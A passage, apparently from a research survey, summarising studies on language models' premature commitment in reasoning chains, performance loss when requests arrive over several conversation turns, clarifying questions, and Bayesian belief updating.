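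To sort the chains, they computed the rank correlation between a checkpoint's position and its share of agreement. The correlation is 1 if the share climbs steadily and near 0 if it stays flat. They counted chains below 0.4 as prematurely confident. A share that wanders up and down also gives a low correlation, so this threshold will also catch some chains whose answer was not fixed early. A different measure, which compares early with late checkpoints, classified more than 87% of the chains the same way.

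OpenAI's o3-mini then checked every statement in each chain for flaws such as misread questions, ignored evidence and unsupported conclusions. The table shows the average number of flaws per chain.

| Questions | Prematurely confident | Gradually confident |
|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CSQA) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| Law school admission test (LSAT) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
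| Reasoning about long stories (MuSR) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The difference in how often the reasoning is flawed is large for common-sense questions and small for science and stories, so premature confidence is a more useful warning sign on some tasks than on others. Among correct answers to the common-sense questions, with the threshold at 0.5, 12.5% of the prematurely confident chains had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. The difference is therefore not due only to wrong answers, which tend to have bad reasoning anyway.

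The most common flaw was a final answer that contradicted the reasoning before it. One question was which ideas James, who thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, might not like. The model wrote that James would probably favour the option "control model", but then answered "manual". From the first checkpoint onward, at least 92% of the forced answers had been "manual".

### Reasoning that builds on a first guess

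A model may settle early simply because it reads its own text. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, describe this in what they call the hypothesis lock-in model:

1. The model draws a first guess from the question.
2. It writes its reasoning with that guess in its input, so text that supports the guess is more likely than text that contradicts it.
3. It bases its confidence on how consistent the whole chain is.

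Under these assumptions, more reasoning makes the model more confident but can't turn a wrong guess into a right one. Beyond some length, the model's confidence should therefore exceed its accuracy.

Hiremath and Hiremath tested this on 47 trick questions, mainly with one small model, Llama-3.1-8B. Some confident wrong answers stayed the same when the model had more room to reason. But the average mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.015 with heavy reasoning, whereas the theory predicts an eventual rise. Scalena and colleagues also saw models drop wrong guesses, which is hard to reconcile with a strict lock-in.

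A weaker claim, that wrong text makes recovery harder but not impossible, has better support. Ballon and colleagues took reasoning chains that had led weaker models to wrong answers on GPQA and gave the opening portions to stronger models. When the stronger models saw the first 20% of a chain and could continue reasoning, they reached the right answer in 43–68% of cases. When they saw 80%, they reached it in 26–50%. Some of the drop is probably because the questions in the 80% condition were harder, since the weaker model was still getting them wrong late in its reasoning.

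In *TopoBench*, Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues (2026) inserted a commitment to a wrong path into correct partial solutions to grid puzzles. This lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on two types of puzzle. Prompts that encouraged models to plan and backtrack did not meaningfully improve performance.

A model can commit to a wrong answer that was not its first guess. *The Image Still Has a Say* (Pan, Xu and Shen, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of its reasoning errors, the wrong option had taken a permanent lead by the middle of the reasoning chain. But before any reasoning, the right option was slightly ahead on average, with a score of 0.285 against 0.268, and the wrong option overtook it within the first quarter of the chain.

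Pan and colleagues compared each option's score under the original image with its score under blank, blurred or unrelated images, and found that the original still raised the right option's score more than the others'. They then shifted some of the model's attention from its own answer-related text to the relevant parts of the image, without changing the chain of thought. This raised accuracy by an average of 2.6 points across six models. In these cases, the model still had the evidence it needed but gave its own text too much weight.

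### Rewards for the final answer alone

Reinforcement learning often rewards a correct final answer however the model reached it. Gai and colleagues studied the effect of this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. At some stages of training, the model stopped reasoning and wrote only the final equation. When they told it to write out its reasoning, it solved 59% of 100 problems, and a checker found 169 flaws. A version that had kept writing out its reasoning throughout training solved 98%, with 2 flaws.

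Gai and colleagues found that hard problems make early commitment worse, even though a model that guesses at them will rarely get the reward. They attribute this to two forces.

*Reasoning utility* is how much accuracy a model gains by developing its answer gradually instead of fixing it early. It was estimated by training one model to build confidence slowly and another to commit early, then comparing their scores. *Reasoning accessibility* is how readily the model produces gradual reasoning early in training. In one pair of Countdown tasks with similar utility, the task with higher accessibility led to less premature confidence. In another pair with similar accessibility, premature confidence was lower on the task with higher utility.

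As problems get harder, utility rises at first because guessing stops working, then falls once the model fails whether it guesses or reasons gradually. Accessibility only falls, because the model rarely produces a sound chain that builds gradually on hard problems, so training has little to reinforce.

Larger models also show more premature confidence, even before reinforcement learning. Among untuned Qwen3 models answering chemistry questions, it became more common as size increased from 1.7 to 4 to 8 billion parameters. Gai and colleagues think this shows that larger models tend to commit too early. Part of the trend may have a simpler explanation, which is that larger models know more facts and can answer more of these questions without reasoning. The trend also held among correct answers alone, which fits this explanation.

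### Questions and formats that invite an early decision

Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether a user who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10.

Some runs required the answer in the STAR format (situation, task, action, result). All 40 sampled runs with this format and a role description were wrong, compared with 85% of those without a system prompt. Jo suggests that filling in the recommended action commits the model to a decision. The rest of the data support this only weakly. When the prompt combined STAR with details about the user, the error rate in thinking mode was also 85%, and a prompt without STAR reached 100% when thinking was off. The question itself, which mentions a short distance,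 seems to cause most of the errors.

Longer reasoning hardly helped. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model was still wrong in 85–100% of sampled runs, depending on the prompt. In one chain it raised the possibility that the car might already be near the car wash, but it didn't settle where the car was, which decides the question. In an earlier round with a limit of 1,024 tokens, many chains ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, which made thinking seem to reduce the error.

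Jo also used a second model to interpret the activations just before the recommendation. Its output indicated a leaning towards walking in five of six runs that then recommended driving. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that walking was the original model's default and that reasoning occasionally overrode it.

Formatting can also distort the measurement of a model's answer. Ballon and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B often wrote a command to draw a box around its answer, which pushed its forced answers towards option A and made its measured accuracy fall over the last tenth of the chain.

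### Training a model to settle later

Gai and colleagues turned their measurement into a training method called *progressive confidence shaping*. It builds on a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several chains for each question and the training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The new method also cuts each chain at six points, from 0% to 100%, and forces ten answers at each. The share of correct answers at the six points, c₁ to c₆, gives a penalty:

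P = η × (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

The training subtracts P, weighted by η, from the chain's score. The examples here use η = 1. If the shares rise evenly from 0 to 1, P is −0.7, so the chain gains 0.7. If the forced answers are correct at every point, the terms cancel and P is 0. If the chain starts right and ends wrong, with the shares falling evenly from 1 to 0, it loses 0.7.

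The formula gives no absolute penalty to a chain that is right from the beginning, which only misses the bonus. A chain that is wrong throughout also gets 0, so the method does not directly punish early commitment to a wrong answer. This also affects the finding about hard problems, because Gai and colleagues use the same formula, without η, to measure premature confidence on Countdown. An average near 0 on a hard task may partly reflect chains that never found the answer.

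On a hard version of Countdown, the method raised accuracy from 19.1% to 61.1% and reduced the share of chains with a flaw from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. Some of the gain on the hard version came from partial credit, since a chain that reaches the right answer partway but ends with a wrong one can still earn a bonus. When Gai and colleagues applied the method only to chains with a correct final answer, accuracy on the hard version still rose by 24 percentage points, compared with 42 before.

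The gains outside Countdown were smaller. Accuracy on science questions rose by 3 to 6 points. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the number that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 11 to 13 (a Pass@64 of 36.7% to 43.3%).

The bonus depends on when the right answer becomes available, not on the quality of the steps, so a chain that opened with irrelevant remarks could also earn it. The drop in flaws makes it unlikely that the Countdown model improved mainly by opening with such remarks. The trained models' chains also disclosed what influenced them somewhat more often. On AIME problems with a misleading hint, the share of chains that acknowledged the hint rose from 15.2% to 22.2%.

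### When an early answer is good enough

On an easy question, an early answer is usually right, and further reasoning takes time and money without improving it. Datta and colleagues used a probe to stop the reasoning once the answer looked settled, which saved about 500 tokens per query and reduced accuracy by less than 2%.

Committing early can raise accuracy when the token limit is tight. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. When they stopped the model at 512 tokens, its accuracy was 63.5% with the instruction and 59.7% without it. Part of the gain came from finishing in time, since the share of questions with a completed correct answer rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. On questions where the model was still reasoning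 at the limit both with and without the instruction, accuracy was 2.7 points higher with it. At 2,048 tokens, the benefit was too small to be sure of.

Zhou and colleagues state exactly when stopping pays:

gain from stopping = P(the current answer is right) − P(the final answer will be right)

Suppose two reasoning chains each have a 50% chance of ending with the right answer, but the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first chain and 25% in the second. Stopping now would raise the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points in the first chain and lower it by 25 in the second. A forecast of whether the final answer will be right is 50% for both chains, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

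To estimate the second probability, Zhou and colleagues continued reasoning chains four times from each of 379 points where a model with 1.5 billion parameters already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the 379 points all four continuations kept the right answer. Even stopping each chain at its best checkpoint, which requires knowing the correct answers, would have raised overall accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points, and by 2.5 for a larger model. None of the practical rules they tested improved accuracy while using fewer tokens, so on problems like these the reason to stop early is almost entirely to save tokens.

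Longer reasoning can look more harmful than it is because chains on easy problems tend to finish first. Among chains still running, the smaller model's accuracy fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. But when Zhou and colleagues followed the same chains over each interval, accuracy rose by a total of 8.5 points. The apparent decline came from correct chains finishing and leaving the group.

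### Telling harmless from harmful commitment

Neither the point at which a model commits to an early answer nor its confidence in that answer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Ballon and colleagues found that confidence rose at similar rates for right and wrong answers as the reasoning progressed. Carlon and colleagues found that when an early answer was wrong, the model had often assigned it most of the probability.

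Committing early does not harm the answer when further reasoning would have led to the same one. This includes easy questions the model gets right and some questions it gets wrong. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines a model that predicts events. When the model was forced to answer without reasoning, its answer matched its usual one on 67% of questions. When the forced answer was wrong, the correct one was usually missing from the candidates. In those cases the model needs new information, which longer reasoning is unlikely to supply.

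Committing to an answer does harm when the model has a reason to change it but doesn't. The car-wash chain mentioned the deciding fact, the reasoning about James supported a different option, and the image still favoured the answer that had been abandoned in the text. One way to look for such cases is to change the deciding fact and check whether the answer changes too. Another is to continue the chain several times from an early point and compare the answers. Most of the losses Zhou and colleagues measured came from a few problems. At 12 of their 379 points, the original chain had gone on to a wrong answer, and new continuations from those points kept the right answer only 47.9% of the time, compared with 98.0% elsewhere. Disagreement between continuations could therefore identify the problems where stopping early is risky.

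Nearly all of these experiments use questions that contain all the information the model will get. In a conversation, the deciding detail may come in a later message, and an agent may find it only in the result of its next tool call. Fixing an answer early may therefore lead to errors in these settings even if it is safe on exam questions. Scalena and colleagues did not test agents, and they warn that cutting off even a small share of reasoning chains too soon may be unacceptable in medicine, law or safety.

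## Unclear requests that are filled in over a conversation

People often start with an incomplete request and add details as they go. A model that answers the first message has to guess the missing details, and its guesses become part of the input for every later reply. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the resulting drop in performance by giving models the same tasks all at once and in pieces over several messages.

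### The split-task experiment

Laban and colleagues took about 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each one into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The user adds in later messages that the fight is with his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and, last, how fast they melt. A model that answers just before the last detail will probably give three hours, but the correct answer is five.

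GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which piece to reveal next, so it could answer a question about melting with the piece about melting. Fifteen models attempted six kinds of task: code, database queries, tool calls, maths, table captions and summaries. Each model tried each instruction ten times in each format.

On average, models scored 39% lower when the instruction came in pieces. Rewording the instruction explains little of this drop, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original score. The scoring even favoured the split version because, as Laban and colleagues note in the 2026 version of the paper, a model could answer at every turn and its best answer counted. Scores did not drop this way in a translation task where each message added two sentences, probably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones.

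Laban and colleagues divide the loss in performance into two parts. *Aptitude* is a model's score in its better runs on an instruction (the 90th percentile), and *unreliability* is the gap between its better and worse runs (the 90th percentile minus the 10th). Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%, to an average gap of about 50 points. The models could often still do the task, but not consistently. Aptitude can stay high even when a model fails often, since a model that solves a maths problem in only six runs out of ten still gets full marks for aptitude on it.

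Models also did worse when they answered early. The table covers only code and maths because in the other four tasks models nearly always attempted an answer after the first message.

| When the first answer attempt came | Average score |
|---|---|
| First fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| Second fifth | 40.5 |
| Third fifth | 51.7 |
| Fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| Last fifth | 64.4 |

This comparison doesn't prove that waiting causes the improvement, because the problems that models answer early may differ from those where they wait. Three of the fifteen models also scored lower in the last fifth than in the one before it.

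### Newer models

The 2025 scores come from models that are now old. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team repeated the test, the average drop fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) reports a September 2026 rerun of the six tasks. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 lost 21.1. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points in this test and about 28 in the original experiment, so part of the apparent progress comes from differences between the tests. GPT-5.6 Luna's loss was a little under a third smaller than GPT-4o's in the same test. Grok 4.5 scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest loss.

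*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) left out captions and summaries and found a much larger drop. GPT-5.2 fell from above 91% to 48.5%, below the 53.6% of the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. Recent models still have the problem, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the test. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that letting a model look up documents does not remove the problem.

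### An assumption that survives a correction

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, give an example from a real conversation about software for grouping and plotting data:

1. The user asks for code that uses a method called UMAP.
2. The model's code measures the distance between data points with the Jaccard metric.
3. Three turns later, the user writes "use t-SNE instead", naming a different method.
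4. The model switches to t-SNE but keeps the Jaccard metric, which introduces a bug.

After the correction, the model changed the method's name to t-SNE but kept a setting from the old method. When the researchers removed the earlier reply from the input, the model wrote correct t-SNE code.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write replies within 150 real conversations, and a second model judged that 14.3% of turns contained errors or habits carried over from earlier replies. The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and none of the 96 flagged errors in the three most common categories remained. This makes the length of the conversation an unlikely cause. It is weaker evidence about how much models rely on earlier replies, since a model can hardly copy code that is no longer there.

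### Two explanations

Laban and colleagues attribute much of the problem to models relying too heavily on their own earlier answers. Even correct programs were 27% longer when the instruction was split across a conversation than when it was given all at once, which suggests that the models had kept material from earlier attempts.

In *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o reviewed failed conversations about problems the models could usually solve in a single message. GPT-4o traced 70–90% of the errors to earlier replies. The final reply resembled the previous one about as closely in successful conversations as in failed ones, so models seem to reuse earlier replies whether they are good or bad.

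Liu and colleagues think the main problem is a mismatch between what users mean and what models assume. They write the probability of a reply as

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | conversation)

where the sum runs over everything the user might want. The first factor describes how well the model carries out a request it has understood, and the second how well it infers the request. Liu and colleagues argue that only the second gets worse. Given an incomplete message, a model assumes what an average user would mean and answers that, because its training rewards helpful answers. The simulated user then adds the next detail without objecting to the wrong assumption, and the model may take this as approval.

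They also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because the missing information is not in the conversation. That is true of the early turns, but the user has revealed everything by the last message. They support the argument with a relative loss of about 60% that hardly varies between models. This figure appears to be the share of the score that models kept, rather than lost, in the original experiment, where it ranged from about 50% to 66%.

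An experiment by Laban and colleagues helps separate the two explanations. At the end of a failed conversation, the user restated every detail in a list and told the model that its earlier answers were wrong. GPT-4o's score on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when the user listed the same details in a new conversation. Making the request explicit recovered a little over half of the loss, which supports Liu and colleagues' explanation. The remaining 14 points suggest that the old conversation still interfered after the request was clear.

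Li and colleagues tested the effect of the model's own replies more directly by replacing all but the last with the word "Acknowledged" and generating the last one again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points on average, compared with an average drop of about 19. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.3 points on tool calls to a loss of 13.3 on code, where earlier replies probably contain useful work. Over-reliance on earlier answers seems to explain much of the problem with tool calls but much less of it elsewhere.

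### Remedies and their effects

Warning the model that the request may arrive in pieces raised scores by only about 1%, according to Laban and colleagues. Removing deliberate randomness from token choice still left a gap of about 30 points between better and worse runs. Other remedies change what the model reads, and the table shows their effect on GPT-4o-mini, averaged over code, database queries, tool calls and maths.

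| Remedy | Tested by | Split request | With remedy | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat all earlier details in each message | Laban and colleagues | 50.4 | 61.8 | 86.8 |
| Restate everything once at the end | Laban and colleagues | 50.4 | 66.5 | 86.8 |
| Summarise the conversation | Liu and colleagues | 53.6 | 54.7 | 86.9 |
| Store and retrieve facts about the user | Liu and colleagues | 53.6 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
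| Have a second model rewrite the request | Liu and colleagues | 53.6 | 73.9 | 86.9 |

Restating everything at the end is hard in practice because nobody knows in advance which message will be last. Rewriting the request worked best. A second model reads the conversation, writes one complete request and passes only that to the assistant. It follows rules, drawn from a few earlier failures, such as using only what the user said and "ignoring AI responses and speculative examples". Rewriting clarifies the request and also removes the old answers, so its success fits both explanations. Users can do something similar by asking the model to consolidate everything they have told it and pasting the result into a new conversation.

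Chen and colleagues change the model instead. During training, they reward a final reply more if the original model assigns it a high probability when given the complete request in one message. They report better results than with ordinary fine-tuning, including when the user starts with a wrong detail and corrects it later. Teaching a model to hold back its answer would not help in that case, because the first message looks complete.

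### Finding and repairing the faulty turn

Deleting all of a model's earlier replies also removes the useful ones, so Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in failed conversations. In 48.4% of 157 conversations with a right-or-wrong outcome, at least one replacement led to success. Some of these successes were luck, since each conversation got several attempts and repeated runs often gave different results. In a smaller test with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply raised the score by 8.5 points more than only regenerating the rest of the conversation.

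This method finds the faulty reply only by trying each one and checking the result against a known answer. Loci, the method in *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026), estimates where the fault lies from the user's rejection of a proposal. It treats a conversation as a series of recorded requirements, each of which rules out some of what the user might want.

Suppose a user looking for a flight says "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records the opposite, "before 6 p.m." It has also recorded that the flight must be direct and cost less than $300. The user rejects its proposal, and two flights remain. Flight A is direct and cheap but leaves at 7 p.m., so it breaks one recorded requirement. Flight B leaves in the morning but has a stop and costs $400, so it breaks two. If each record has a 90% chance of being right, the simplest version of the method gives the flights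 these weights:

- A: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081
- B: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009

These become 90% for A and 10% for B when scaled to add up to 1. A record must be wrong if it rules out the flight the user wants. The departure time rules out A, so that record has a 90% chance of being wrong, while the other two records have a 10% chance each. Loci deletes a record if this probability is high, asks the user to confirm it if moderate, and otherwise leaves it alone.

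Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on games of twenty questions in which Llama 3.1 8B misinterpreted some of the exchanges. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 further interactions to reach the right answer, compared with 20.2 when checking the most recent records first and 41.8 when starting over. Loci also located errors better than Llama did when Llama was asked to diagnose its own conversation.

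The advantage was smaller in dialogues about practical requests such as hotel bookings, where Loci needed 2.6 interactions, compared with 3.2 for starting again. Loci also requires a list of everything the user might want and assumes that the user's wishes stay the same. If the user has changed their mind, it will look for a misunderstanding that never happened. It starts only after the user rejects something, which is too late if the assistant has already deleted files.

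### When a clarifying question is worth asking

Asking a question before acting can prevent such a mistake, but only if the reply could change what the model does. In the snowball problem, asking whom Jay is fighting wouldn't affect the answer, but asking whether any snowballs melt would settle whether it is three hours or five. For the request to clean up a folder, "Do you want me to delete anything?" distinguishes the two main interpretations. "Is this folder important to you?" does not, because people both sort and delete files in important folders. Even a useful question has to be worth the interruption, which depends on how likely a wrong guess is and how much harm it would do.

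Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a request is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports this from a test with 575 ambiguous questions and 425 clear ones, which were needed because a model that always asked would otherwise look perfect. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does the same for agents, pairing tasks in which they should hold back with similar tasks in which they should act. It also cites earlier tests in which ten models asked too little, a problem that grew as conversations went on, and in which agents invented missing details for tool calls.

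In *ClarifyCodeBench* (2026), models could exchange up to six rounds of messages about ambiguous programming tasks, but all of them were poor at asking about the important missing requirements. Reasoning before replying could improve the code but did not reliably improve the questions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) makes it easier to train models to ask for missing information by turning ordinary test questions into conversations in which a simulated user reveals only the details the model asks for.

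For agents, the timing of a question matters as well. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user, and ran each model 100 times. GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude's came 50% of the way through. A question at that point can still improve the rest of the work, but the agent may already have taken steps that cannot be undone.

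## How models change a belief when evidence conflicts

A user's reply, a test result or tool output can contradict a model's earlier conclusion. Researchers can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much the model should change its belief, then check whether it changed too little (*under-updating*) or too much (*over-updating*). Models make both errors, sometimes in the same experiment.

### Measuring the size of a change

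Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition:

log posterior odds − log prior odds = log likelihood ratio

For many pieces of evidence, researchers plot the observed change in the model's belief against the change that the evidence justifies, then fit a line. Bayes' rule requires a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means the model updates too little, and a slope above 1 means it updates too much.

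Suppose a model gives two hypotheses even odds and then sees evidence that is four times as likely under the first. It should then give the first a probability of 80%. With a slope of 0.5, it multiplies the odds by only 2 (the square root of 4) and reaches 67%. The shortfall can add up over several observations. The agent that began with a 5% probability that its systems were real should reach 93% after five independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. With a slope of 0.5, it would reach only 45%.

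In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) measured this slope in models trained only to continue text, not to act as assistants. In one item, a speaker says they like reading "social observers", and the researchers measured how much this remark shifts the model's odds between Jane Austen and Shakespeare as the speaker's favourite author. They calculated the justified change from the probabilities the model itself gives the remark after each author's name. The test therefore measures whether the model is consistent with itself, even if it is wrong about Austen.

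All ten models, from five families, changed their beliefs less than the evidence justified, with slopes of observed against justified change between 0.30 and 0.48. Larger models were more consistent. The correlation between observed and justified changes rose from 0.48 in a small GPT-2 to 0.74 in the largest model tested, which has about 15 billion parameters. A high correlation with a low slope means that a model responds more to strong evidence than to weak evidence, but too little to both.

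The test itself may account for some of the under-updating. The slope was lower when the model assigned the evidence sentences a lower probability, and Imran and colleagues suspect that the sentences' unlikely wording is part of the cause. Errors in estimating how much the evidence should change the belief would also lower the slope.

### Beliefs that drift in a predictable direction

The likelihood ratio is hard to state for most real evidence, but belief updates can be checked without it by using the *martingale rule*. Under this rule, a rational agent's expected next belief equals its present belief, because an agent that expects to become more confident already has a reason to be more confident now.

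Suppose an agent gives a diagnosis a 60% probability and orders a test. The test is positive in 80% of cases if the diagnosis is right and in 30% if it is wrong. A positive result has a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6 and would raise the agent's belief to 80%. A negative result has a probability of 0.4 and would lower it to 30%. The agent's expected belief after the test is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%, the same as its belief before the test.

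He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested models against this rule in *Martingale Score* by fitting a line, across many questions, that predicts the change in a belief from the earlier belief. The score is the slope of this line, and it should be 0. A positive score means that beliefs move further in the direction they already lean, which the researchers call *entrenchment*. For example, if the score is 0.1 and the line predicts no change for a belief of 50%, a belief of 80% would rise to 83% and one of 20% would fall to 17%. A negative score means that beliefs tend to move in the opposite direction, as they do when new evidence overrides them.

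A second model rated the belief expressed at each step of a chain of thought. The score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and type of question. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts of events, 0.086 for decisions on whether to accept academic papers and 0.103 for opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds. Across all the setups, including debates between two copies of a model, telling the models to think critically barely lowered the average, from 0.075 with no system prompt to 0.072. Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts.

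These scores describe what happens while a model reasons, and He and colleagues did not test how it responds to evidence it has looked up. The scores also depend on how the text sounds. If a model opens tentatively and ends decisively because people write arguments that way, the score will be positive even if the model's underlying belief has not changed.

### Resisting facts that overturn an answer

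*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested how models respond to new facts, using invented words so that the models could not rely on memory. For example, a model might be told that a "kitylu" normally has some property, and later that one particular kitylu is an exception. After each fact, the model was asked whether a conclusion followed, and answered yes, no or unknown. For turns where the model had just answered yes, the paper compared its accuracy on facts that supported the conclusion with its accuracy on facts that overturned it. The paper treats a large gap as a sign of *confirmation bias*, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it.

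The table shows the gap for some of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Properties inherited from a category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22 | 48 |

GPT-5.1 answered correctly after only 3.5% of the facts that overturned a rule-based conclusion. The gap in accuracy between supporting and overturning facts could come from a preference for evidence that agrees with the model's earlier answer, or from simply repeating that answer. A model that always repeated its last answer would be correct after every supporting fact and wrong after every overturning one, giving a gap of 100 points.

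Some models recognised that a fact weakened a conclusion and still kept their answer. In the tests on rules with exceptions, the models also said whether each fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the overturning facts as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20.3% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so saying "weakened" and still answering "yes" isn't strictly a contradiction, but "yes" was no longer correct under the rules in these cases.

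### New evidence that erases a strong belief

Other experiments show the opposite error. In a February 2026 addition to *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o about the hypothesis that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. The model's prior belief in the hypothesis was 0.96. When they added 25 facts for it and 25 against it to the prompt, the model's belief fell to 0.51, as if its prior had no influence.

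Agarwal and colleagues avoid this with an explicit update, which gave 0.74. Their system asks the model for its verdict many times before it sees the evidence and many times afterwards, then pools the verdicts. If the model said "true" in all 30 samples before the evidence and in 15 of 30 after it, the pooled estimate would be

(1 + 30 + 15) / (2 + 60) = 0.74

where the extra 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting point.

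This calculation preserves some of the prior, but 0.74 may not be the right answer. It is roughly the average of 0.96 and 0.51, because the method weights the two sets of samples equally, and users can change that weighting. If the 50 facts were equally strong and independent, they would cancel out and Bayes' rule would leave the belief at 0.96, so even the explicit update would have moved too far. The experiment tested only one hypothesis on one older model.

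*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence of over-updating. Five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments on proteins, chemical reactions and catalysts over ten rounds, with each round's results added to the prompt. A judge model used their reasoning to estimate how likely each option was to be part of the best solution. The martingale score was negative throughout, which points to over-reaction and rules out entrenchment.

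They also used a test from economics that compares how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls. In its standard form, movement is the squared change in belief, and uncertainty is p(1 − p). For any Bayesian agent, movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average. In the diagnosis example, the average squared change is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06, and uncertainty also falls by 0.06, from 0.24 to an average of 0.18. The models' beliefs moved more than their uncertainty fell, even when the researchers replaced the chemical terms with words for cars and trees.

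The first update was about three times as large as later ones. This can be rational, since early results often carry the most information, so the excess movement is better evidence of over-reaction than the size of the first update. However, the judge may have mistaken a plan to try an option for a belief that it was the best. The researchers' cross-check, which inferred beliefs from the options chosen, has the same problem.

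Errors in measuring beliefs can make a rational agent appear to over-react. If a reading of the earlier belief is too high by chance, the next change will look like a fall, which pushes the martingale score below 0. Akke and colleagues corrected for this and still found over-reaction. The same bias cannot explain the positive scores that He and colleagues found, because it lowers the score. The results more likely differ because the models in He and colleagues' work mostly elaborated on their own first impressions, while the biochemistry models received new measurements every round.

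### Withdrawing support for a conclusion

When a piece of evidence is withdrawn, a model should believe what the remaining evidence supports. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) includes a task in which a model must choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the model chooses B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority, but B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

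Ten models answered the first question correctly every time. After the withdrawal, they were right in 93.1% of cases where the answer should change but in only 46.7% of cases where it should stay the same. The table shows accuracy after a withdrawal on this task and three established tests, with and without a short chain of thought.

| Task | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, direct | Should change, with reasoning |
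|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| Tracking a situation (bAbI) | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

The models often treated the loss of one reason as evidence against the conclusion. In some chains of thought, they excluded the candidate who had lost priority and compared only the other two. The situation-tracking test was an exception because, without reasoning, the models did worse there when the answer should change.

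When the answer should not have changed, telling five of the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning on examples of withdrawn evidence helped much more, but mainly on the kind of task used in training.

In Ding's experiments on corrected facts, a withdrawn day of the week continued to influence later predictions. The two results are compatible because a withdrawn statement can still affect a model's word probabilities even as the model gives up a conclusion that other evidence supports.

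### How much evidence stands behind a belief

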